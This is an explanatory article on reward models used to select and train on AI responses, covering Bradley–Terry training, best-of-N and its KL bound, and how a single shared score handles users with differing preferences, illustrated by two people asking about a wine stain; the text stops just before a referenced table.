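# Reward models as the only guide for selecting AI responses, and their limits when personal preferences differ

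## How does a reward model choose among sampled responses?

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a prediction of how much people will like the response. Developers train reward models on human judgements and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Reward models are needed because a language model draws each next word at random from a set of probabilities, so sixteen runs of the same prompt normally give sixteen different responses, some better than others, and one has to be chosen. The language model that writes the responses is the generator, the N responses it writes for one prompt are the candidate pool, and whatever picks from the pool is the selector. When the selector is a reward model, it picks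 the response with the highest number.

Suppose two people, Mara and Tomas, send an assistant the same prompt: "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" The generator can write a concise, three-sentence response that says to blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with a little detergent, and then wash it as usual. It can also write a detailed, 300-word response that adds how to treat a dried stain, which bleaches damage dyed cotton, and why to check the shirt before tumble drying it. Both are correct, but Mara wants the concise one because she is standing at the sink, while Tomas wants the detailed one because he ruined a shirt last month.

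### From comparisons to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering, and the other offers no explanation beyond calling it physics. Almost anyone would pick the first. In the wine stain example, the choice is a matter of taste, but the annotator's form still records only which response was chosen and which was rejected.

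*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, is an influential early account of this work at scale. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which the authors considered quite high. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what each customer wanted. The authors acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its writer intended.

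Preference collection has since moved into products. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert shows ChatGPT placing two answers side by side, the public Chatbot Arena site letting voters declare a tie, and demos that collect only a thumbs up or down. On some forms, raters also mark how much better the winner is. Anthropic's researchers used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle for early versions of Claude. Almost everyone reduces these ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of the grading. The Llama 2 team at Meta tried to keep it by requiring a wider score gap for strongly preferred pairs, but according to Lambert, the Llama 3 team saw diminishing gains and dropped the idea.

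To turn choices into numbers, developers borrow a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, and that is mathematically the same as the Elo system for rating chess players. Every item has a hidden positive strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r take any value, positive or negative, which suits the output of a neural network. The formula becomes

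P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Say a reward model scores the detailed response to the wine question at 1.8 and the concise one at 1.0. The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that annotators will pick the detailed response 69 times in 100.

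Training starts from an ordinary language model. Developers remove the last layer, which produces the next-word probabilities, and substitute a small layer that outputs one number at the end of the response. They then adjust the parameters to minimise this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the annotator picks the detailed response and 1.17 if the annotator picks the concise one. Either way, the update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, and the change is larger in the second case because the prediction was worse. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, a single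 response could appear in as many as eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in one pass through the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch.

According to Lambert, a reward model's single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and whatever the annotation form encouraged. The Bradley–Terry formula is an approximation that has worked well enough to remain in use, but human preferences are not guaranteed to fit it.

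The formula uses only the differences between scores, so it leaves the scores themselves partly undetermined. Adding 5 to the score of every response to the wine question changes none of the predicted choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training generators from comparisons without a separate reward model, formally defines two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x), where f depends only on the prompt x. Equivalent functions predict identical preferences, so the shift can differ from one prompt to the next. OpenAI set the average score of its contractors' own demonstration answers to zero, but this applies the same constant to all prompts, so each prompt's scores can still shift separately. A 1.8 on the wine question and a 1.2 on a tax question therefore do not establish that the wine answer is better. This does not affect the choice among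 responses to a single prompt, because the shift is the same for every candidate.

### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-N sampling. The generator independently writes N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system shows the user the highest-scoring response and discards the rest. This method doesn't change the generator's parameters, and all of its computation happens at the time of use.

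Best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses, improves results on general benchmarks. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reflective Sampling for Aligning Language Models*, tested it on several open models of the time. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 22.9% with one response per prompt, 31.0% with best-of-16 and 32.9% with best-of-32. On the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from 55.7% to 69.5% with best-of-16, then fell to 68.2% with best-of-32. That drop is within the noise of a 500-prompt test, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that naively drawing more candidates can make the chosen response worse. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so the gains reflect general appeal and don't show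 whether any particular person was better served.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyses a softer version of the rule, which draws a response from the candidate pool at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score). With a very large β, this is effectively best-of-N, and with β = 0, the scores have no effect. If the pool contains one concise and one detailed response and β = 1, Mara and Tomas each have a 31% chance of getting the concise one.

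### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N in effect creates a new distribution of responses, tilted toward high scores. Researchers measure the tilt by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw responses from the new distribution, work out for each how many times likelier it is there than under the plain generator, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Zero means that nothing has changed, and a small value suggests that the generator's original abilities largely survive. For best-of-N the bound, in natural logarithms, is

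KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

The expression can be derived from ranks. Let u be the fraction of the generator's output that scores no higher than a given response. If scores vary continuously, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary sample, and the largest of N such draws has density N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of the ratio of this density to the uniform density is log N + (N−1)·log u. For the largest of N draws, log u averages −1/N, so the average of the whole expression is log N − (N−1)/N.

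For N = 16, log 16 is 2.773 and 15/16 is 0.9375, so the bound is about 1.84. The exponential of 1.84 is about 6.3, so at the bound a selected response is typically about six times as likely as under the plain generator. No response can become more than 16 times as likely, because it has only 16 chances to appear in the pool. The bound grows slowly with N, reaching only 4.55 at N = 256.

For some years researchers quoted the expression as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, and their counterexample can be applied to the wine stain question. If the generator has only two possible outputs, the concise response and the detailed one, each with probability one half, best-of-16 returns the concise response only when all 16 draws are concise, a 1 in 65,536 chance. The KL divergence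 is then about 0.69, far below the bound of 1.84, and it can never exceed log 2 however large N becomes. Even with this modest divergence, Mara's chance of getting the concise response she wants falls from one half to almost zero.

The ceiling is nearly exact for real responses, which are long and seldom repeat word for word. Beirami and colleagues show that the true value falls below the ceiling by at most 2N(N−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely single response. For N = 16 that is 480δ, which is negligible if no response has more than a one-in-a-million chance. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the proof to less restrictive conditions and shows that the ceiling is exact when scores vary continuously and every response has a different score.

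Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-N beats a single fresh response at most N/(N+1) of the time when the same reward model scores both, or 94% for N = 16. The fresh response is in effect a seventeenth sample, and each of the 17 is equally likely to get the top score.

### Training on the selected responses

Writing sixteen responses in order to show one is expensive. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) starts from that cost and offers a way to fine-tune a generator so that a single draw imitates the best of N. A plainer method is a loop, which practitioners often call rejection sampling. In the form that Ye and Ng describe, it runs as follows:

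1. Fine-tune a generator on labelled examples.
2. Take a fresh set of prompts and sample N responses to each.
3. Score every response with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt, or else everything above a threshold.
4. Fine-tune the generator on the kept responses, together with the data from earlier rounds, using the ordinary next-word training loss.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new generator.

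In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that systems that use a reward model to choose among sampled responses usually generate 10 to 30 or more per prompt. He lists Llama 2 and OpenAI's WebGPT as examples, but says the method is among the least documented in the field and has no standard implementation.

The rule for keeping responses affects how many training examples each prompt contributes. Lambert's lecture uses a grid of five prompts with four responses each. Keeping the best response per prompt gives one training example for each prompt. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole grid gives the third prompt two examples and the fifth none, and Lambert cautions that this can favour easy prompts. The shift problem makes this worse because comparisons don't determine how scores on one prompt line up with scores on another. A ranking across prompts,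 or a single threshold for all of them, therefore depends partly on offsets that the training data didn't determine.

If the loop runs on the wine question with N = 4, and the generator starts out writing the concise response half the time, the first selection keeps a concise response once in 16 times. If fine-tuning copied the selected responses perfectly, the new generator would write the concise response at that same rate, and the second selection would keep it once in 65,536 times, the same rate as one round of best-of-16 from the original generator. Real loops don't follow these numbers exactly, because fine-tuning copies imperfectly and the older data stays in the mix, but they move in the same direction. The loop therefore affects Mara more than best-of-N alone does. Under best-of-N, the generator keeps writing concise responses and a different selector could pick one for her, but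 after enough rounds of the loop, the pool contains hardly any.

Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model while the generator is still producing a single response. At each step, the reward model scores the possible continuations, and these scores raise or lower each one's chance of coming next. Best-of-N instead compares the scores of N finished responses.

### What "sole supervision" means

A reward model is the sole supervision when its score alone decides which sample the user sees or the generator learns from, and no information about the particular user enters the decision. The generator determines which responses are in the pool, but the choice among them depends on r(x, y), a function of the prompt and the response that doesn't take the user as an input. Usually, developers train one shared reward model on many people's comparisons, with no record of who made which. Mara and Tomas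 typed the same prompt, so although their pools may differ by chance, any given pool yields the same winner for both of them. With the scores above, a pool that contains both responses yields the detailed one. Mara could add "keep it short" to her question, but the reward model would then be scoring responses to a different prompt.

In 2024, Ye and Ng wrote that it is hard to align outputs with diverse and personalised preferences when the reward model is the only supervision. This was one of several criticisms of repeated random sampling in their introduction, and it helped motivate their own sampling method, which adds a description of the user's preference to the prompt. They also noted that if the preference a user would state is already built into the reward model, the plain score r(x, y) is enough and the description adds nothing to it. This exception covers Tomas but not Mara.

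## What does a single score measure when people disagree?

If all annotators had the same tastes, a shared reward model's score would reflect how much they like a response. When their tastes differ, the score reflects something else, which a few lines of arithmetic can show for the case of two responses.

### Two groups and one score

Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with personal scores in place of shared ones. Call a personal score a utility, meaning how much a response is worth to that person. For the members of group g, let d_g be the utility of response A minus the utility of response B, so that each member picks A with probability sigmoid(d_g). If group g supplies a share w_g of the comparisons, the pooled win rate is

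P(A preferred to B) = Σ w_g · sigmoid(d_g).

The training loss is lowest when the model's predicted win rate equals the actual one. With plenty of data, the learned gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled rate:

r(A) − r(B) = log(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose 70% of annotators resemble Tomas and prefer the detailed response to the wine question by 1 unit of utility, while 30% resemble Mara and prefer the concise one by 4. The pooled win rate for the detailed response is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018, or about 0.517, and its log-odds are about 0.069, so it gets the higher score. Yet the average utility gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the concise response is worth more to the population.

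Best-of-N always selects the highest-scoring response, so the detailed response wins even though its lead is only 0.069. With β = 1 and one response of each kind in the pool, the softer rule that Aminian and colleagues analysed would give Mara the concise response about 48% of the time.

The sigmoid hides how strongly Mara prefers the concise response. A preference of 4 units makes her choose it 98 times in 100, so a stronger preference can add at most two more. If she preferred it by 400 units, the pooled win rate for the detailed response would drop only to 0.512. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove in *The Sign Estimator* that ordinary reward model training makes this mistake for a range of two-group populations, and that the loss in average utility has no upper limit as the minority's preference grows.

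They also show that when there are many responses and the differences between them follow a normal distribution, the learned preferences are a weighted average of individual ones. Each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of that person's choices, so the people who choose most consistently have the least influence. On the wine pair, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for Tomas and 0.018 for Mara.

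All of this assumes that four of Mara's units are worth four of Tomas's, and that how consistently a person chooses shows how strong their preference is. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone may pick British spelling every time and barely care about it.

### Noise and disagreement look the same

A pooled win rate of 0.517 could also come from a population in which everyone prefers the detailed response by 0.069. The anonymous comparisons would look the same, so a developer who sees only those can't tell which population produced them. Any method that picks the concise response for the first population would therefore also pick it for the second, where the detailed response is the right one to show.

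*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It proves that, if people always choose the response they prefer, no deterministic procedure can rank responses by average utility in every population, even with unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry.

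The problem is clearest when annotators are evenly split. If half prefer a detailed response by 4 units and half prefer a concise one by 4, the average gap is zero, just as it would be if nobody cared which response they got. A developer who only wants to maximise average utility doesn't need to tell these two populations apart. But the difference matters a great deal to a developer who wants to avoid serving anybody badly, because either response fails half the users in the divided population.

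Published agreement figures have the same ambiguity. If all pairs of responses were alike, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors would fit two explanations equally well: each contractor picks the favoured response 84% of the time and errs at random otherwise, or 84% of contractors always pick one response and 16% always pick the other.

Asking people the same question more than once can distinguish the 70/30 population from one where everyone has the same faint preference. If people don't remember their first answer, an indifferent person repeats it half the time, and a person with a 4-unit preference repeats it 96% of the time. The average is 71% in the 70/30 population and 50% in the one with the shared faint preference.

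Shirali and colleagues get this information without repeating questions. They collect two different comparisons from each annotator and train a model to predict both answers jointly. They then give the trained model the same comparison twice, which yields an estimate of V, the variance of the utility gap across people. With m as the average gap, they approximate the pooled win rate as

P ≈ sigmoid(m) + ½ · sigmoid″(m) · V,

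where sigmoid″ is the second derivative. In the wine example m is −0.5 and V is 5.25. The first term alone gives 0.378, and the corrected formula gives 0.529, close to the true 0.517. A developer who knew V could thus see how a narrow majority for the detailed response fits with an average that favours the concise one. The estimator would return only about 1.9 for V here, though, because Mara's preference again lies on the flat part of the sigmoid. The correction would go only part of the way. In the authors' own simulations, doubling the correction's theoretical strength brought the result closer to the optimum.

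Other kinds of data also help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what alignment researchers have taken from social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining individual preferences into a collective decision. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of types in a population. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can do the same in some models, and the time a person takes to answer can indicate how strongly they feel. However, repeated choices reveal the strength of a preference only because people choose inconsistently. If Mara always picked her favourite, a complete record of her choices would show which responses she prefers but not how strongly, and a developer would have to ask her.

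### Looking for disagreement in anonymous data

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy that needs no identities. Distributional preference learning gives each response a range of possible utilities in place of one score. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the loss for a comparison that A wins is

loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

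where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread s represents differences in hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

With only two responses, this method can't detect disagreement any better than others can, because score distributions with equal means fit an even split whatever their spread. Comparing more responses can help reveal disagreement, as a synthetic test shows. In the test, each response has a position on a line from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a response at its position. From 0.8 upward, half the people value it at twice its position and half at zero. A divisive response therefore beats every uncontroversial one exactly half the time, however highly people value the uncontroversial one, and no single score per response can reproduce that pattern. The method correctly gave the divisive responses a large spread.

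The next test used a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain, r², was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict without labels showing which criterion each annotator used. The spread of predicted utilities can also guide a more cautious choice, in which responses are ranked by the bottom 1% of their predicted utilities. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Cautious ranking reduced the distributional model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%. With this ranking, its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against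 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The method is of limited use to Mara because it can show a developer that people disagree about the detailed response, but not whether she prefers it.

### With many responses, the score follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a shared reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by Borda count, a measure with a long history in voting theory, given unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative.

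Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate over its opponents. At the minimum of the loss, no small change to any one score lowers the loss. That happens only when each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted average always rises with the response's own score, so the two rankings must match.

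Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, because all the scores depend on the same parameters. The survey includes a theorem that even the simplest such model, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank one response below another when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

Borda scoring tends to reward compromise. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups and three summaries of a text. All three groups value the medium-length summary at 1. The first group values the long summary at 4 and the short one at 0, the second does the reverse, and the third values both at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count because it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time.

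The order also depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. In another example from the same paper, one group rates three responses 6, 1 and 4, and a second group rates them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. If the first two responses appear equally often in the comparisons and the third makes up 2% of the sample, the second response also wins the Borda count. If the third response's share rises to 4%, the first response overtakes the second, although nobody's tastes have changed. The paper also estimates utilities from the answers to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys to see how often this could happen with real opinions. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, including the top option on 136.

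Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility when individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. This condition fails when one response divides people more sharply than the others.

Aouad and colleagues need only symmetry, meaning that every possible deviation from the average is as common as its opposite. Their sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts whether the higher-scoring response won, ignoring the size of the gap in scores. In simulations with language models standing in for real users, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the simulations did not impose symmetry. In the wine example, the concise response would still lose, because the 70/30 population is asymmetric and a majority of the comparisons favours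 the detailed response.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound how much average utility a method can lose. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person prefers A to B with probability sigmoid(β × utility gap), so a larger β means more reliable choices. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, across all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

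When each person supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.07 at β = 4, and it approaches β/2 for large β. The 70/30 example fits the framework with β = 4. If each person gets zero utility from the response they like less, the detailed response is worth 0.25 to Tomas and the concise one 1 to Mara. The average utilities are then 0.175 for the detailed response and 0.3 for the concise one, a ratio of 1.71.

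More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse because of the same flattening as before. A person who nearly always picks the better response gives little sign of how much better it is. Gölz and colleagues use this in their proof. A small minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the rest, while the majority gets a small utility from every response except the special one. The group sizes are balanced so that every pairwise vote is a tie. The special response has the highest average utility, but it looks like all the others in the data, and with many responses a guess will almost certainly miss it.

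Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. If the generator can move all its probability to the top-scoring response, the distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². When developers keep the generator close to its starting point, as they do in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Gölz and colleagues use three responses to show how a reward model can favor one that almost nobody wants. Most people love c, mildly like a and get nothing from b, but a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all the comparisons are between c and either a or b. Because the minority reliably chooses b over c, b can beat c slightly more often than a does, and so gets a higher score than a. If the generator rarely writes c, the choice is usually between a and b, and the reward model scores b above a. Best-of-N would make the same error on a pool that contained only a and b.

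A different training method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in an average head-to-head vote, rather than fitting a score. For the wine question, it still chooses the detailed response, which wins 51.7% of the votes. The distortion guarantees are for the worst-case population, so typical losses may be much smaller.

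### Can one model serve every group?

The distortion results concern the average, and a minority can fare badly even when the average is high. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compare a generator trained on the shared reward with one trained for a single group. They prove that the shared generator falls short for that group by at least a constant times ε(1 − w), where w is the group's share of the population and ε measures how much its preferences differ from everyone else's. The guaranteed minimum shortfall is therefore largest for a small group with distinctive preferences.

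The paper calls this an impossibility result. It assumes that rewards are weighted sums of bounded features and that training penalises departures from the original generator. The proof sketch bounds the shortfall by the square of the distance between two reward functions, while the final formula is linear in ε(1 − w), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact expression. The theorem also sets a demanding standard, since any single generator will fall short of a tailored one for somebody. It therefore does not establish that pooled rewards are worse than other ways of training a shared model.

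In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different tastes, and one reward model was trained on both. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices with 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy. When one group was ten times the size of the other, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

Direct training is also difficult, even with labels from every group. Shirali and colleagues study methods that train the generator directly on comparisons, as *Direct Preference Optimization* does, and assume that one person of each type judges every pair. They found a loss that leads to the generator with the highest average utility, after allowing for the usual penalty on moving away from its starting point. The loss works because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds that a unanimous panel prefers A over B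 are e raised to the sum of its members' utility gaps. For a panel of seven people like Tomas and three like Mara, the sum is 7 − 12 = −5, so unanimous panels favour the concise response by about 148 to 1.

But such a panel would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 comparisons, and this loss discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the optimum must discard every comparison on which people disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the old and new generators assign to them. A developer can avoid this limitation by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the data with the result, but this requires training and storing more models.

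### Which rule should combine people's preferences?

One reply to these results is that a system that shows everyone the same response has to combine their preferences somehow. Mara and Tomas would disagree even without a reward model. Using one resolves their conflict by a rule that few developers consciously chose, and the dispute is over whether to replace that rule, and with what.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the case for average utility with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer users need the information badly. Average utility is higher if the chatbot includes it, even though leaving it out gets the higher Borda count. They also warn that giving more weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging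 stated utilities would also reward people for exaggerating. Annotators still have a reason to misreport their preferences under the Borda count, since they can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival.

Halpern and colleagues say Borda is attractive because it tends to choose a response with broad support, one that few people strongly object to. They also point out that an average ignores how utility is distributed across people. A response worth 2 to everybody has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, ranks the first response higher.

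Chakraborty and colleagues go further and maximise the utility of the worst-off group. Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best explains that person's choices. It then retrains each model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Each step of the generator's training then improves its result for whichever group is currently doing worst. In a test on 50 prompts, ordinary training with a ten-to-one majority produced responses that beat the original model's 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. With the worst-off rule, the figures were 57.5% and 60.0%.

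Comparisons don't fix the zero point of anyone's utility, which is a problem for a worst-off rule but not for averaging. Suppose the system may randomise between the two wine responses. If zero is the value of each person's less-liked response, the worst-off person does best when the system shows the detailed response 80% of the time, which gives Mara and Tomas 0.8 units each. If zero is instead the value of each person's favourite, the best share for the detailed response is 20%, and the comparison data fit both zero points equally well. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the data. This rules out both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare unless a developer adds an assumption about where zero lies.

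Voting on rankings doesn't require people's scores to share a zero point or a unit. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes replacing the shared reward model with a jury of learned reward models, one for each of many people. Each model is described by a few weights on shared components. The generator writes a varied set of candidate responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, developers collect a few comparisons from new people, fit only their weights, and add their models to the jury.

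Freedman tested this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities she specified by hand. Each jury of 30 voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. Juries from a single century chose the same response under all four rules in seven of nine cases, but the mixed jury did so on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often chose one response under the two rules that rely on first-place votes and another under Borda and under Copeland, which counts how many rivals each response beats by majority. The choice of voting rule therefore seems to matter most when jurors disagree, although three questions and simulated annotators are weak evidence.

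Freedman also bounds the error added by jurors whose views lag behind the public's. If jurors come from the last k rounds of recruitment and values shift by at most δ per round, this added error is at most (k − 1)δ/2. A larger k brings in more jurors, so the jury represents the population more accurately, but their views are older.

Unlike a pooled reward model, a jury makes the rule visible and easy to change, but it again discards strength of preference. Doubling all of a juror's utilities doesn't change their ballot, so a jury of 21 people like Tomas and nine like Mara, choosing between the two responses, picks the detailed one under any of Freedman's four rules.

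The conflict eases if the system may show different people different responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe the simplest case, in which two equally common types of people each get utility 1 from their own favourite response and 0 from the other. Any rule that ignores a person's type, even a random one, gives an average utility of one half, while a system that knows each person's type achieves 1. Their method learns from one comparison per person and extends the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a given list, even when the groups overlap.

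In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The gain depends on how well group membership predicts taste. Distortion approaches 1 if nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the system is allowed to serve it. If membership is unrelated to taste, the old worst-case limit still applies. Mara would benefit only if something the system knows about her, such as her account settings, is correlated with a preference for short answers.

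## How much does one user gain when a shared score makes the choice?

A shared reward model picks the same response for Mara and Tomas from a given pool. Whether that response suits either of them better than a random candidate depends on how closely the scores follow that person's own utility. The size of the gain or loss also depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ in value to that person.

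### The expected gain from best-of-N

Take one prompt and one user. Over the generator's responses to that prompt, let the user's utility have average μ and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be its correlation with the selector's score. A ρ of 1 means that the score ranks responses exactly as the user would, 0 means that it is unrelated to the user's taste, and −1 means that it ranks them in reverse. Assume that utility and score are jointly normal. Both then follow bell curves, and utility is a straight-line function of the score plus independent scatter:

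utility = μ + ρσZ + scatter,

where Z is the score rescaled to have average 0 and standard deviation 1. Best-of-N picks the largest Z. The scatter has no influence on the choice, so it still averages zero for the winner. A random candidate is worth μ on average, so the expected gain from selection is

gain = ρ · σ · M(N),

where M(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.34 for N = 64.

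An oracle selector, which ranks responses by the user's own utility, has ρ = 1 and gains σ · M(N), the maximum possible. On average, a shared score captures a fraction ρ of that gain, whatever the size of the pool. *Exact Bayes Regret and Asymptotic Optimality in High-Dimensional Gaussian Bandits* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with random features. If the learner ranks options using estimated feature weights, its share of the possible gain is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights. If these weights represent a person's tastes, two people with opposite weights can't both gain from one ranking.

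A user with negative ρ loses more as N grows, so a developer who uses more computation on selection makes this user worse off. At ρ = −0.3, the expected loss is 0.31σ with 4 candidates, 0.53σ with 16 and 0.70σ with 64.

A large pool also cannot make up for a weak correlation, because M(N) is never more than √(2 log N). With ρ = 0.05, a gain of one σ requires M(N) = 20, which takes at least e^200 candidates. *The random analyst* (2026) studies the related problem of a researcher who searches through many analyses and reports one. When the search criterion is almost unrelated to the error in the reported result, biasing that result noticeably also takes an extreme number of independent candidates.

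A developer can estimate ρ from responses that have both kinds of rating. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the ordinary sample correlation. If Mara rated 50 responses to one prompt and the true ρ were 0.45, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.11. If the ratings come from several prompts, the developer needs to subtract each prompt's mean first, because comparisons don't fix the average score for each prompt.

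A user's gain can also be estimated from pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives the link between accuracy and lost reward when both true scores and errors are normally distributed. For two random candidates, the score and the user favour the same one with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, so a ρ of 0.45 corresponds to an accuracy of 65%. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42.0% for the minority, which would imply correlations of about 0.63 and −0.25 if the simulated annotators chose without error. With best-of-16, the majority would then gain 1.1σ and the minority would lose 0.44σ.

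### Common and personal taste

Part of what makes a response good is common to nearly everyone. Nobody wants advice that sets the wine stain permanently. Other qualities, such as length, are a matter of personal taste. Suppose a user's utility is the sum of a common part and a personal part that are uncorrelated with each other, and that the score measures the common part perfectly and is unrelated to the personal part. Then

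ρ = √(common share of the variance in utility).

If 20% of the variance is common, ρ is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, so choosing by the shared score gives the user about 45% of the gain that an oracle selector would. With σ = 1, the user gains 0.46 when the shared score chooses from 4 candidates, 0.79 from 16 and 1.05 from 64. An oracle selector, which knows this user's taste, would provide a gain of 1.03 from just 4 candidates, about as much as the shared score does from 64.

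These figures are averages, and in the same example the winner of best-of-16 is worse for the user than an average candidate about one time in five. The reward model scores the winner above a newly sampled response 94% of the time, but the user would prefer the winner only about 72% of the time.

The common share depends on what the generator writes, so it isn't fixed for a given person or task. A weak generator makes many mistakes that everybody dislikes, so a shared score can improve the choice a lot. As the generator improves, the candidates differ less in correctness and fluency but may differ just as much in style. The table shows the effect of shrinking the variance of the common part while the variance of the personal part stays at 1. The noisy score is the common part plus independent errors with a variance of 0.25.

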